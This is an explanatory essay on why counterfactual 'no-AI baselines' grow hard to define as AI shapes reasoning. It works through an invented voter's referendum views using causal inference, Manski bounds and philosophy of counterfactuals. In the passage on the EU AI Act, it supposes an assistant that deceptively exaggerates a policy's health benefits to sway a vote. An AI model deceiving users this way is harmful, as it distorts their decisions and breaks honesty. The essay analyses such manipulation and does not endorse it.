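# Why no-AI baselines become undefined as AI mediates most human reasoning

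## What a no-AI baseline is and what it is used for

A no-AI baseline is what a person or a society would believe, decide or achieve without artificial intelligence. Researchers and regulators compare what actually happens with this counterfactual to judge what AI has changed. Medicine often makes the same kind of comparison. A drug helps a patient if she does better with it than she would have without it, and everybody knows roughly what "without it" means. The comparison is harder for AI because people use it to learn about a subject, weigh it and discuss it, and they form their beliefs through those activities.

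Suppose Ana's city will hold a referendum on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. She had barely heard of such charges, so she asked an AI assistant to explain them. Later she had it work out what the fee would cost someone who drives in twice a week, and over a few evenings she argued with it, mostly about whether the charge is fair to people on low wages. She has decided to vote for the charge. Her no-AI baseline is what she would have thought about it without AI.

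The question can be read in four ways, which differ in how much of the world changes when the AI is removed. The table lists each reading with a made-up score for Ana's support, from 0 to 100. Her actual score after those evenings is 70.

| Baseline | Whom it describes | Ana's answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-self | Ana as she was before she used AI | She knew next to nothing about the charge and disliked the sound of it. | 40 |
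| AI-withdrawn | Ana as she is now, with AI taken away | She still backs the charge, but struggles to answer a colleague who calls it unfair. | 65 |
| Non-user | Ana had she never used AI while everyone around her did | She leans towards the charge after reading leaflets and talking to friends, many of whom had asked an assistant. | 55 |
| AI-free-society | Ana in a society where nobody had AI | She is undecided after a campaign that ran on other arguments, if the city proposed a charge at all. | 45 |

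Subtracting each baseline from 70 gives an AI effect on Ana of 30, 5, 15 or 25 points. Two people could agree on every fact about her and report effects that differ by a factor of six if they used different baselines.

The earlier-self score is the easiest to obtain, because Ana could have filled in a questionnaire at the time. But it attributes to AI the effects of everything else that happened to her in between, such as a new job nearer the centre or a winter of bad air. The AI-withdrawn baseline errs in the other direction when used to measure what AI did to her belief state (everything she believes at a given time, and how strongly). She remembers most of what the assistant taught her after it is switched off, so that baseline already contains much of its influence. The ten-point difference between the non-user and the AI-free society comes entirely from other people's use of AI, such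 as a friend who repeated an argument from a chatbot or a campaigner who drafted a leaflet with one.

### What the baselines are for

The simplest use of a no-AI baseline is to measure how AI influences beliefs. To test whether an assistant pushes voters towards supporting congestion charges, researchers compare what voters think with the assistant to what they would think without it. They usually do this with an experiment in which a control group does not get the AI. But if people in the control group use AI at home every day and put it aside only for an hour, the experiment uses an AI-withdrawn baseline, even if the write-up calls it something else.

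A second use of the baseline is to tell manipulation from acceptable persuasion. Ana may have changed her mind because the assistant gave her good reasons, and few people would object to that. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible definitions of manipulation by four elements: whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Of these, harm most directly needs a baseline. The paper cites a definition by Richens and colleagues under which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened.

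To judge whether a system has left someone better off, Carroll and colleagues point to attempts to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how the person would have changed without the system. They reject the simplest baseline, the person's initial state, which would make any large departure from it count as harm. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Ana would have learned something about the charge before polling day anyway, so the fair comparison is with where she would have ended up by then without the system, and a questionnaire from two years ago cannot be used to establish that.

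European law contains a baseline of the same kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under three conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

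The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that same month, interpret the word "otherwise" in three ways. For manipulative techniques, the guidelines compare people's decisions with what they would normally have decided had nobody subjected them to the technique. For deceptive techniques, the comparison is with what people would have done without exposure to the AI interaction or to the deceptive content. To separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, the guidelines refer to decisions that people might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play".

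These can come apart. Suppose Ana's assistant grossly exaggerated how far congestion charges reduce asthma. With an honest assistant she would still have come round to the charge, because the argument about faster buses had already convinced her. With no assistant at all she would have voted against it. Then her decision is one she would not otherwise have taken if "otherwise" means "without the AI interaction", and one she would have taken anyway if it means "without the deceptive technique". Only the comparison with no interaction is a no-AI baseline. The others leave the AI in place and change its conduct, or change what Ana knows about it. (Her case would probably fall outside Article 5 regardless, since a vote for a road toll is hard to describe as significant harm.)

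In practice an authority does not have to reconstruct how Ana in particular would have decided. The European Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law, which requires proof only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it distorted any actual consumer's behaviour. Market surveillance authorities are likewise to consider whether a technique is likely to impair the decision-making of an "average" individual in the group that the system affects. They may consider specific people where the average is hard to apply, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. This test lightens the burden of proof but still requires a baseline, because somebody has to judge how the average member of the group would have decided. If most of the group already reasons with AI, its average member does too.

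The Commission's wording does not bind any court. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding and notes that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Practice had not settled the matter either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

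The remaining use of a no-AI baseline is to measure how much AI adds to people's performance. Suppose Ana gets 17 of twenty factual questions about the charge right with the assistant and 11 without it, but would have got 13 without it two years ago, when she still did her own sums and read the small print. AI adds six points to what she can do alone now, but only four to what she could do then, because she has since lost some of her skill. An employer who wants to know how she would perform during an outage needs the current score of 11, while the earlier 13 is the better baseline for judging whether the technology has made her more capable.

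AI developers use the same sort of comparison to assess danger, testing whether a novice with a chatbot gets further on a hazardous task than a novice with only a web search. The web-search condition became harder to describe once search engines began putting AI answers above their results.

### Unobserved, impossible to estimate, or without content

People who call a no-AI baseline "unknowable" can mean very different things. The mildest is that nobody can observe it. If Ana used the assistant today, nobody can observe what she would have done today without it. This is true of every counterfactual about an individual, such as whether a headache would have continued without aspirin, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Researchers mostly work around it by comparing averages across similar people instead of estimating the effect on one person.

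That remedy needs similar people who go without AI. Imagine that 95% of commuters of Ana's age and education use an assistant, and that the rest refuse on principle. We can learn little about Ana from the refusers' opinions about a congestion charge, because whatever makes people refuse AI may also affect their views of traffic cameras and city hall. Nobody can then estimate the baseline, even as an average, because the example violates positivity, the requirement that some comparable people remain both with and without the treatment. Even where comparable non-users exist, the data can mislead if one person's outcome depends on whether other people use AI, which statisticians call interference.

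The baseline may also have no definite content, because "without AI" describes many different worlds. Language models might never have been built, or the government might have banned them last spring. Ana might spend the same evenings reading library books, or she might watch television and vote on instinct. The phrase also leaves open whether her search engine keeps the machine-learned ranking it had long before chatbots, and whether the newspaper still has the reporters it let go. Ana supports the charge in some of these worlds and opposes it in others, and no amount of data will show which one the speaker meant. Such a baseline lacks consistency, the condition that the treatment, or its absence, is specified well enough to fix one outcome.

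Either of the last two problems can occur without the other. Suppose the city switched off every AI assistant on 1 March and changed nothing else. The question of what Ana would think on 1 April is fairly definite, though there may be no data that bear on it. Now suppose a polling firm finds a thousand people who tick "I do not use AI" and averages their views. The firm has an estimate, but it remains unclear which no-AI condition it describes.

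This vagueness does not always matter. If Ana opposes the charge in every no-AI world that someone could reasonably mean, the question still has a definite answer. The problem grows with the number of steps in her reasoning that went through AI, because someone has to specify what would have replaced AI at each step.

### How much people reason through AI in 2026

How close we are to this depends on how many people are like Ana. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half use chatbots at all, and roughly a quarter use them daily, including 12% who use them several times a day and 4% who use them almost constantly.

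About four in ten adults use chatbots to find information, the most common purpose, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. The US television programme Good Morning America reported that 20% of adults use them for medical advice and 20% for diet and fitness information, which are perhaps the uses closest to making decisions. One in ten adults uses them for emotional support. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% use them for news, the category closest to a referendum on a road toll.

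News use looks similar elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% across its markets, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. The wider survey behind these figures reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a source is, so this last group delegates some of the evaluation of news as well as the search for it.

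Search engines expose many more people to AI than chatbots do, and those people make less of a deliberate choice to use it. Gottfried and colleagues report that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten do not, and the remaining tenth are unsure. Good Morning America reports that 49% use chatbots. Even if all chatbot users read the summaries, at least 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of the non-users. Treating everyone who does not use a chatbot as being "without AI" therefore misclassifies many people. The Reuters Institute reports that Google had rolled out its summaries in every market the institute surveyed except France, though for now Google withholds them from some searches, particularly those about breaking news.

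This is still far from AI mediating most human reasoning. Half of American adults use no chatbot, three quarters do not use one daily, and looking something up or reading a summary is a small part of thinking a question through. The figures cover how many people use AI and for what purposes, but not what share of their reasoning passes through it, which is unknown even for the 4% who use chatbots almost constantly. Ana, who used an assistant to learn about her referendum, weigh it and discuss it, involves AI in more of her reasoning than nearly everyone else does.

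She is, however, the kind of user anticipated in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that assistants could become counsellors and that people could turn to them when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. The paper also considers a world in which some people rely on such assistants and others have none, which is closer to what the surveys show.

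The half who don't use chatbots are also not a random sample. Roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use one, compared with four in ten or fewer of those under 50, and six in ten non-users give lack of interest as a major reason. About seven in ten non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year. Gottfried and colleagues' figures therefore suggest that the United States will have people to compare Ana with for some time, though many of them will be much older than she is and less curious about the technology.

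## When a question about life without AI can be answered from data

To compare Ana with people who do not use AI, researchers use the potential-outcomes account of causation, which is standard in medicine and much of economics. On this account, every person would have one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and the treatment's effect on that person is the difference. Let Y(1) be Ana's support for the congestion charge if she uses AI and Y(0) her support if she does not. She used AI, so her score of 70 is her Y(1). Her Y(0) was not observed, and the 55 points for her non-user baseline were made up.

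An effect in this sense is always a comparison between two actions. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (2005) gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, an evening with an assistant might leave Ana better informed than an evening of television would, but worse informed than an evening reading the city's own traffic study.

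Researchers usually get around the missing outcome by comparing averages, which can hide effects on individuals. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) use an imaginary table showing whether each of twenty people, Zeus and his relatives, would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die with it and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would save six people and kill six others. An AI system that turned six voters towards the charge and six against it would also have an average effect of zero, so AI could have changed many minds even if a study found that it "did not move opinion".

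In a real study, each patient's outcome fills only one column of that table. The untreated patients' average can still stand in for the treated patients' missing one if the groups are comparable, meaning that the treated patients would have had the same average outcome if they had gone untreated. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, apart from chance differences. Without it, researchers compare people who are alike in measured traits such as age and education, and hope that no unmeasured difference affects the result. Hernán and Robins stress that no one can verify this from the data, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

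Besides comparable groups, the method needs positivity, consistency and no interference. The spread of AI makes all three harder to satisfy.

Positivity requires comparable people both with and without AI. They need to be comparable only on traits that matter to the comparison, so a study doesn't need non-users of every eye color. Positivity tends to fail in one group at a time. If doctors give a new heart to every patient in critical condition, there are no untreated critical patients to learn from, even if the hospital has many untreated patients with milder disease. Similarly, many older Americans never use a chatbot, but a researcher looking for thirty-year-old programmers who don't use AI may find none.

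Consistency fails if either condition is too vague to determine a single outcome. "Using AI" can be as vague as "without AI", since it covers both arguing with an assistant for an evening and glancing at a summary above the search results.

Interference would occur in the transplant example if Hera's operation upset Zeus so much that he did not survive his own. Similarly, Ana has a different Y(0) for each pattern of AI use among her friends.

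Randomised trials have these problems too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run trials of how AI access changes human performance. The paper documents rapidly changing models, shifting user baselines and porous real-world settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers may update a model during a study, and that people in the control arm may open a chatbot of their own.

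### How the range widens as non-users disappear

We can calculate how much we lose when positivity fails. Suppose AI has reached some residents of Ana's city but not others. Let p be the share of residents it has not reached, and suppose 40% of them support the charge. What share of all residents would support the charge if AI had reached nobody?

The untouched contribute 0.4p, since for them nothing changes. The other residents make up 1 − p of the population, and without further assumptions all of them might have opposed the charge or all of them might have supported it. So

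0.4p ≤ no-AI support ≤ 0.4p + (1 − p).

The table shows what happens as p falls. For the last column, suppose 60% of the people AI has reached support the charge. AI's effect is then the city's actual support minus its no-AI support.

| Untouched share (p) | No-AI support | Actual support | Effect of AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% to 46% | 42% | −4 to +6 |
| 0.5 | 20% to 70% | 50% | −20 to +30 |
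| 0.1 | 4% to 94% | 58% | −36 to +54 |
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 60% | −40 to +60 |

The range for no-AI support has width 1 − p, the share of people whom AI has reached. When AI has reached everyone, the opinion data rule out no level of no-AI support. Every range in the last column includes zero, so even when AI is rare, these data alone cannot show whether it raised or lowered support.

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind for missing survey answers in 1989 and for treatment effects in 1990. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he distinguishes the problem from ordinary sampling error. Polling ten times as many residents would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap of 1 − p. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later played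 it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. In Manski's view, researchers should report a wide range if credible assumptions leave one.

In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten US adults did not read AI search summaries and another tenth were unsure. At most about 40% can therefore count as untouched by AI, and that figure still includes chatbot users and people whose friends use chatbots. With p = 0.4 and the invented 40% support, the range is 16% to 76%.

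### Assumptions that narrow the range

Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions. The most popular one, that the missing outcomes are missing at random, reduces the range to a single number. Here it means that AI users would have split 40 to 60 without AI, just as non-users do. The answer is then 40% for any p above zero, even if only one resident in ten thousand is untouched by AI. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it looks especially weak for AI, since the Americans who avoid chatbots are older and often say that the technology doesn't interest them. While people are still taking up AI, researchers can partly check the assumption by asking future users for their views before they start. They can't do this once children start using AI before they have any views on road tolls.

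A milder approach is to look for groups that differ in their treatment but would respond to the treatment in the same way. In Manski's example, three doctors' patients give survival ranges of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three groups would have the same survival rate under the treatment, that rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

The same could be done with districts of Ana's city, on the assumption that they would all show equal support if nobody had AI. Sometimes the data can refute this assumption. Suppose 90% of people are untouched in both a northern and a southern district, and 20% of the untouched support the charge in the north and 70% in the south. Support without AI would then be between 18% and 28% in the north and between 63% and 73% in the south. These ranges do not overlap, so the assumption is false. If only 10% are untouched, the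 same opinions give ranges of 2% to 92% and 7% to 97%. The assumption is no more plausible than before, but the ranges now overlap, so the data no longer refute it. The overlap, from 7% to 92%, is also nearly useless as an estimate. Once AI has reached at least half of the people in each district, the ranges overlap whatever the untouched believe, so this test can never refute the assumption.

Other assumptions specify only the direction of a difference. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, combine two that they had used to study schooling and wages. The first is that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage, and the second is that people who get more schooling would have earned at least as much on average as others even without the extra schooling. For the referendum, the first would mean that AI never turns anyone against the charge, so no-AI support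 cannot exceed actual support, which is 58% when p is 0.1. The second would mean that people who took up AI would have been at least as favourable without it as non-users are, so no-AI support is at least 40%. Together, the two assumptions narrow the range from 4–94% to 40–58%.

That is a large gain, but an assistant, unlike a year of school, can argue either side. A neighbour of Ana's who drives a van for a living may have become more hostile to the charge after the same sort of conversation. The two assumptions can be partly checked against the data, because together they imply that users support the charge at least as much as non-users do. Once there are no non-users left, both that check and the 40% floor disappear. Only the assumption that AI never turns anyone against the charge still narrows the range, to between 0% and 60%.

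Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a general pattern Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also criticises researchers who avoid a wide range by estimating something else they can measure precisely, and compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. A researcher makes the same substitution by reporting what people think after an hour with their chatbots switched off when the question is what a society without AI would think.

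### What "without AI" has to specify

In all of these calculations, "untouched by AI" had a clear meaning. Epidemiologists have argued for years about what happens when the treatment is vaguely defined, and their main example is obesity.

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that studies of obesity and death often fail to define the effect they set out to measure. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) quotes them as saying that the outcome "when assigned to a BMI of 20" is "too vague a concept", because researchers do not know how each person in their data reached a body mass index of 20. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. The question of what gaining 20 kilograms would do to him has no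 single answer, because he could gain the weight either way.

Hernán generalised the argument in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). Whether a swig of fresh water kills depends on the water. A swig from London's Broad Street pump could kill during the cholera outbreak of 1854. Hernán advises adding detail until "no meaningful vagueness remains". But a study of jogging need not record whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that direction doesn't affect their health. The experts could be wrong, and Hernán and Robins concede that judgements of vagueness rest on current expert opinion.

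"Remove AI" leaves open much more than the direction of a jog. It leaves open what Ana would do with her evenings instead, when AI disappears, and who loses it. If her assistant vanishes on the morning of the referendum, she keeps nearly everything it taught her, but if it vanishes two years earlier, she has to learn about the charge some other way. AI might disappear for Ana alone, for everybody in the city, or for the officials who designed the charge as well.

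Safety testers have had to settle these matters in practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, also lists problems with trials that compare people with and without AI. It mentions control arms restricted to "2023 level online resources", a phrase taken from Anthropic. Specifying a date and what participants can use instead of AI is far better than just saying "no AI", but as STREAM points out, it still leaves many design choices open. Participants could get the search engine of 2023, or today's engine with the AI summaries hidden and pages from after 2023 removed. The web of 2023 also already contained some text written by chatbots.

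AI use in Ana's city resembles a habit or custom more than a pill, but that alone does not put it beyond analysis. *Identifying culture as cause* (2024) defends using potential outcomes to study culture, even though people absorb culture from one another over years and researchers cannot assign it at random. It argues that the framework imposes discipline because researchers must define the treatment before they measure its effect.

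### Pearl's reply

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks that Hernán and Taubman have confused a state with the means of producing it. Pearl works with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify which variables respond to which. There, do(X = x) means an imaginary intervention that sets X to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to X. The effect of obesity on mortality is then a definite quantity, however people became obese.

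Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Changing the pressure requires changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, and each of these may have side effects, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Doctors likewise talk about the effects of blood pressure without specifying what raised it. In Pearl's framework, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, so it cannot fail in a particular study.

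This dispute is less about feasibility than it may seem. Hernán and Robins accept that an intervention can be well defined before anyone can carry it out, just as the effects of genetic variants were well defined before gene editing. In an *Authors’ Reply* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce criticise the insistence on interventions but grant that it does not logically require them to be humanly feasible. They object instead that its defenders never make clear what an intervention is. Being unable to switch off every AI system in the world is therefore no objection to a no-AI baseline.

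Pearl's reply works best for the non-user baseline. Let A be the number of hours Ana spends with AI, and set A to zero while everyone around her carries on as before. A complete model would include an equation for how she spends her evenings when A is zero. If she would have read the leaflets, she reads them in the model. Facts about Ana determine what replaces AI, so the person asking the question does not have to choose the replacement or invent a way of keeping her from her phone.

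The reply works less well for a whole society. Pressure is a single quantity with a physical definition, whereas "AI" covers chatbots, search rankings, the software that drafted the leaflets and much else, so someone must decide which variables to set to zero and when. If the model sets them to zero just before the vote, newspapers still lack the reporters they let go, and Ana is still out of practice at reading a budget. If it does so from 2022 onwards, newspapers and schools have years to develop differently. Both are legitimate interventions by Pearl's standards, and they may give different levels of support for the charge. Pearl notes that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", yields a range of values unless the modeller assumes more. "Remove AI" is also partly specified, so his framework can define an effect for each precise version of it but cannot determine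 which version a speaker meant.

Sceptics say that scientists do not know the equations for a system as complicated as the human body, and Pearl answers that the heart responds to fat in the blood whether or not anyone knows how. This is a good answer to the charge that the effect does not exist, at least where the model's variables are clear, but it does not help anyone estimate the effect. Pearl's own example of a useful idealised effect is that of smoking on cancer. Researchers could estimate it from experiments with cigarette advertising and apply the estimate in other countries, because the effect reflects stable biology. How people reason without AI depends on their schooling, what they can read and how recently they practised, so an estimate made in 2019 may be a poor guide to the same city in 2030.

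### A question with a date, a scope and a replacement

Hernán and Robins recommend describing the randomised experiment that would answer the question, which they call the target trial, even if nobody can run it. The guidelines for AI trials include a similar test for reviewers. A well-scoped claim should specify the population, the form of AI access, the counterfactual, the outcome, the study period and how far the claim generalises.

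For Ana's referendum, an experiment could measure how losing access to AI would change average support on polling day among adults in the city who used an assistant at least weekly in January. On 1 March, a randomly chosen thousand of them would lose access to chatbots and AI search summaries and receive the official leaflet and an ordinary list of search results instead. This would take a few months' work and participants who keep to the rules. Random assignment would create a group without AI, which the city no longer has. The result would cover the effect of a thousand people going without AI for one spring while the city around them still uses it.

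Widening the scope of a question can leave it just as clear but without the data to answer it. If a whole city loses its AI assistants on 1 March, the comparison needs other cities, some that lose theirs and some that keep them. If the question is about a whole country going without them since 2022, the comparison needs other countries that did so. Hernán and Robins describe the same difficulty in surgery. Researchers may define a transplant precisely as one by a surgeon who has done at least ten in the past five years, then find that every surgeon in their records has done between five and nine. They can still proceed if they have reason to think the extra experience makes no difference. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how people would vote after growing up without AI, but has data only on people who gave it up in March, would have to assume that growing up with AI makes no difference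 to how people reason once it is gone.

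## Whether there is a fact about what a person would have believed without AI

The potential-outcomes account assumes that Ana has a definite Y(0), her support for the charge without AI, and that the difficulty is finding it out. A sceptic can deny that there is any such value to find. Asking what Ana would have thought would then be like asking the colour of Hamlet's eyes, which no archive could reveal because Shakespeare never settled it. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what makes a counterfactual true.

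### The closest worlds without AI

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of what makes counterfactuals true in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025) quotes Lewis's example that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. On this account, the claim is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they have no tails but everything else is as similar to our world as possible. A world where somebody gives them crutches differs from ours more than necessary, so it doesn't count.

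Write A for "there is no AI", C for "Ana opposes the charge", and A > C for "had there been no AI, Ana would oppose the charge". In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the rule is:

A > C is true if and only if C holds in all of the closest worlds where A holds.

Since only the closest worlds count, adding a detail to the condition can reverse the answer. Perhaps Ana would have opposed the charge if her assistant had been down all spring, but would have supported it if her sister, a bus driver, had also come to stay.

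"Closest" means most similar, and similarity is vague. Lewis accepted this because he thought counterfactuals are vague in the same way. The philosopher W. V. Quine's example was Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's brutality could say he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his weapons could say he would have used catapults. Similarly, Ana would spend her AI-free evenings in the library if we hold her curiosity fixed, and in front of the television if we hold her habits fixed.

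Kit Fine showed in 1975 that overall resemblance can't be the right measure of how close a possible world is to ours. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. If he had, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than one where the war happens. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. The closest worlds first avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then match our history exactly for as long as possible, then avoid even small violations. Approximate resemblance later on counts for little or nothing. The short circuit is an extra small violation, so the world with the war is closer.

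This ranking works well for a brief interruption. Suppose Ana's assistant had been down on the evening she first asked it about the charge. Because the ranking favours a late departure from actual history, the closest worlds match ours until the fault. In them, Ana has the same job and friends, and the same leaflet on her kitchen table. They also keep every effect AI had already had on her before that evening.

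Lewis's ranking still has gaps. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would agree that you would have won if you had bet. They hold the toss fixed even though it came after the choice, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. People would also hold fixed the winter of bad air in Ana's city, because a fault in her assistant would not have changed the weather. Short questions are easier to answer partly because so much can be held fixed.

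### When the closest worlds disagree

Another version of Ana, a generation younger, was born in 2022 and votes on the charge in 2050. An AI tutor taught her arithmetic and history, and an assistant has chosen most of what she reads. She met her two closest friends through an AI matching service, and she supervises software agents at an insurance company.

Removing AI from Ana's life would take something that held back the whole field for decades, not just a server fault, because if one laboratory had failed, others would have carried on. Perhaps a war destroys the chip factories, and Ana keeps the books for a firm in the centre, cycles to work and supports the charge at 80. Perhaps a treaty bans the technology, and she drives a delivery van in from the suburbs and supports the charge at 25. Or perhaps the research reaches a dead end, the city spends its money on wider roads, and nobody proposes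 a charge, so she has no view on one.

Lewis's ranking does not clearly determine which of these worlds is most like ours, because it does not specify how many small breaches add up to a large one, or how to compare a war with a treaty. In 2010, Michael Morreau adapted Arrow's theorem, a result about the impossibility of combining voters' rankings fairly, to suggest that every way of combining many respects of similarity into one overall ranking is problematic. Pearl's causal models do not rely on similarity, but someone has to specify the intervention.

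If the worlds tie, Lewis and Stalnaker give different verdicts. The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, is about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? Lewis holds that neither "would" statement is true, though each man *might* have had the other's nationality. On his account, it is false both that the younger Ana would have opposed the charge without AI and that she would have supported it.

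Stalnaker holds that there is always a single closest world, but that our idea of similarity may be too vague to pick it out. Each way of making the idea precise selects one world. "Ana would have opposed the charge" is true on some of these ways and false on others, so it is indeterminate, but "Either she would have opposed it or she would not" is true on all of them. Ordinary usage gives this view some support. If you deny that I would live if I ate a certain mushroom, I will conclude that I would die. And most people give a 50% chance to the statement that a fair coin that was never tossed would have landed heads, which would be odd if the statement were simply false.

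On either account, there is no missing number for researchers to estimate. If the younger Ana's actual score is 70, the effect of AI on her is −10 points measured against the world after the war and +45 against the world with the treaty. The effect is undefined against the world without a proposal, because there is no score to subtract.

### What chance does to "would"

Alan Hájek thinks the problem is far more general. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, he begins with a coin that nobody will ever toss, and assumes that tossing is a genuinely random process. He argues that it is false that the coin would land heads if it were tossed, because nothing about the world settles how a random process would have turned out.

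A high chance of heads does not help. Suppose a 95% chance were enough to make a "would" statement true, and that each of a hundred voters would independently have had a 95% chance of opposing the charge without AI. Then it would be true that each voter would have opposed it, and so that all hundred would have. But the chance of all hundred opposing it is less than 1%. Hájek makes the argument with 100 million tosses of a heavily biased coin, and it works for any threshold short of certainty. Since under quantum mechanics nearly every everyday event has some chance of going differently, he concludes that most of the counterfactuals people make are false, though often reasonable to assert.

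Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Karen Lewis argued in 2016 that ordinary conversation excludes remote possibilities as irrelevant. H. Orri Stefánsson proposed in 2018 that there are primitive facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. On that view, Ana's baseline is unknown rather than undefined, however much AI has shaped her life. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*, and having to accept them to keep the baseline seems a serious drawback, since nobody could ever check one.

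| View | "Without AI, the younger Ana would oppose the charge" | What else holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | She might have opposed it, and she might not have. |
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Either she would have opposed it or she would not. |
| Hájek | False, with or without a tie | It may still be reasonable to assert such things in simpler cases. |
| Stefánsson | True or false | A primitive fact settles it, but we may be unable to know it. |

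Hájek's argument applies to aspirin as much as to AI, so it gives no special reason to give up no-AI baselines. It is also compatible with claims about chances. In the example of the hundred voters, we can expect about 95 to oppose the charge, even though it isn't true of any single voter that she would oppose it. A researcher comparing group averages needs only the expected number.

The younger Ana doesn't even have a definite chance of opposing the charge. It might be 90% in the world with the treaty and 20% in the world after the war, and nothing determines which world the question is about. The lack of a definite alternative is a bigger problem for a no-AI baseline than chance is.

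### Opinions that form only when someone asks

Even if the no-AI world were completely specified, Ana might have no opinion in it. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, and the pattern suggested that a small group had firm views while a larger group answered more or less at random. Converse called these random answers non-attitudes.

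John Zaller offered a less bleak explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people hold conflicting considerations and answer a survey based on whichever ones come to mind. Ana might favour the charge if a pollster rings while she is stuck in traffic and oppose it if he rings after she has paid her electricity bill, and both answers would be equally hers.

Eric Schwitzgebel gives a philosophical version of this idea. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) considers people who sincerely judge that all races are equally intelligent but do not consistently act as if they are. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that such a person believes the races are equally intelligent or that they don't.

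This is a reason to doubt Ana's earlier-self score of 40, which treats having no opinion as having a lukewarm one. Perhaps the assistant helped her form a view where she had none, rather than moving her by 30 points. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a related worry about research, that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

The evidence does not show that everyone's views are this unsettled. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse had found came from vague survey questions, and that people's underlying attitudes were fairly stable. "She would have had no settled opinion" is also a definite answer to the question of what Ana would have believed without AI. Zaller's account even allows a numerical answer, the average of the responses Ana would give if pollsters asked her on many different days.

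### If the assistant is part of her mind

A different argument concerns what we learn by taking the assistant away. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory.

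If Ana's assistant plays the same role for her that the notebook plays for Otto, switching it off removes some of her beliefs, as a head injury might, rather than revealing her real opinion. The AI-withdrawn score of 65 would then measure her opinion in that impaired state.

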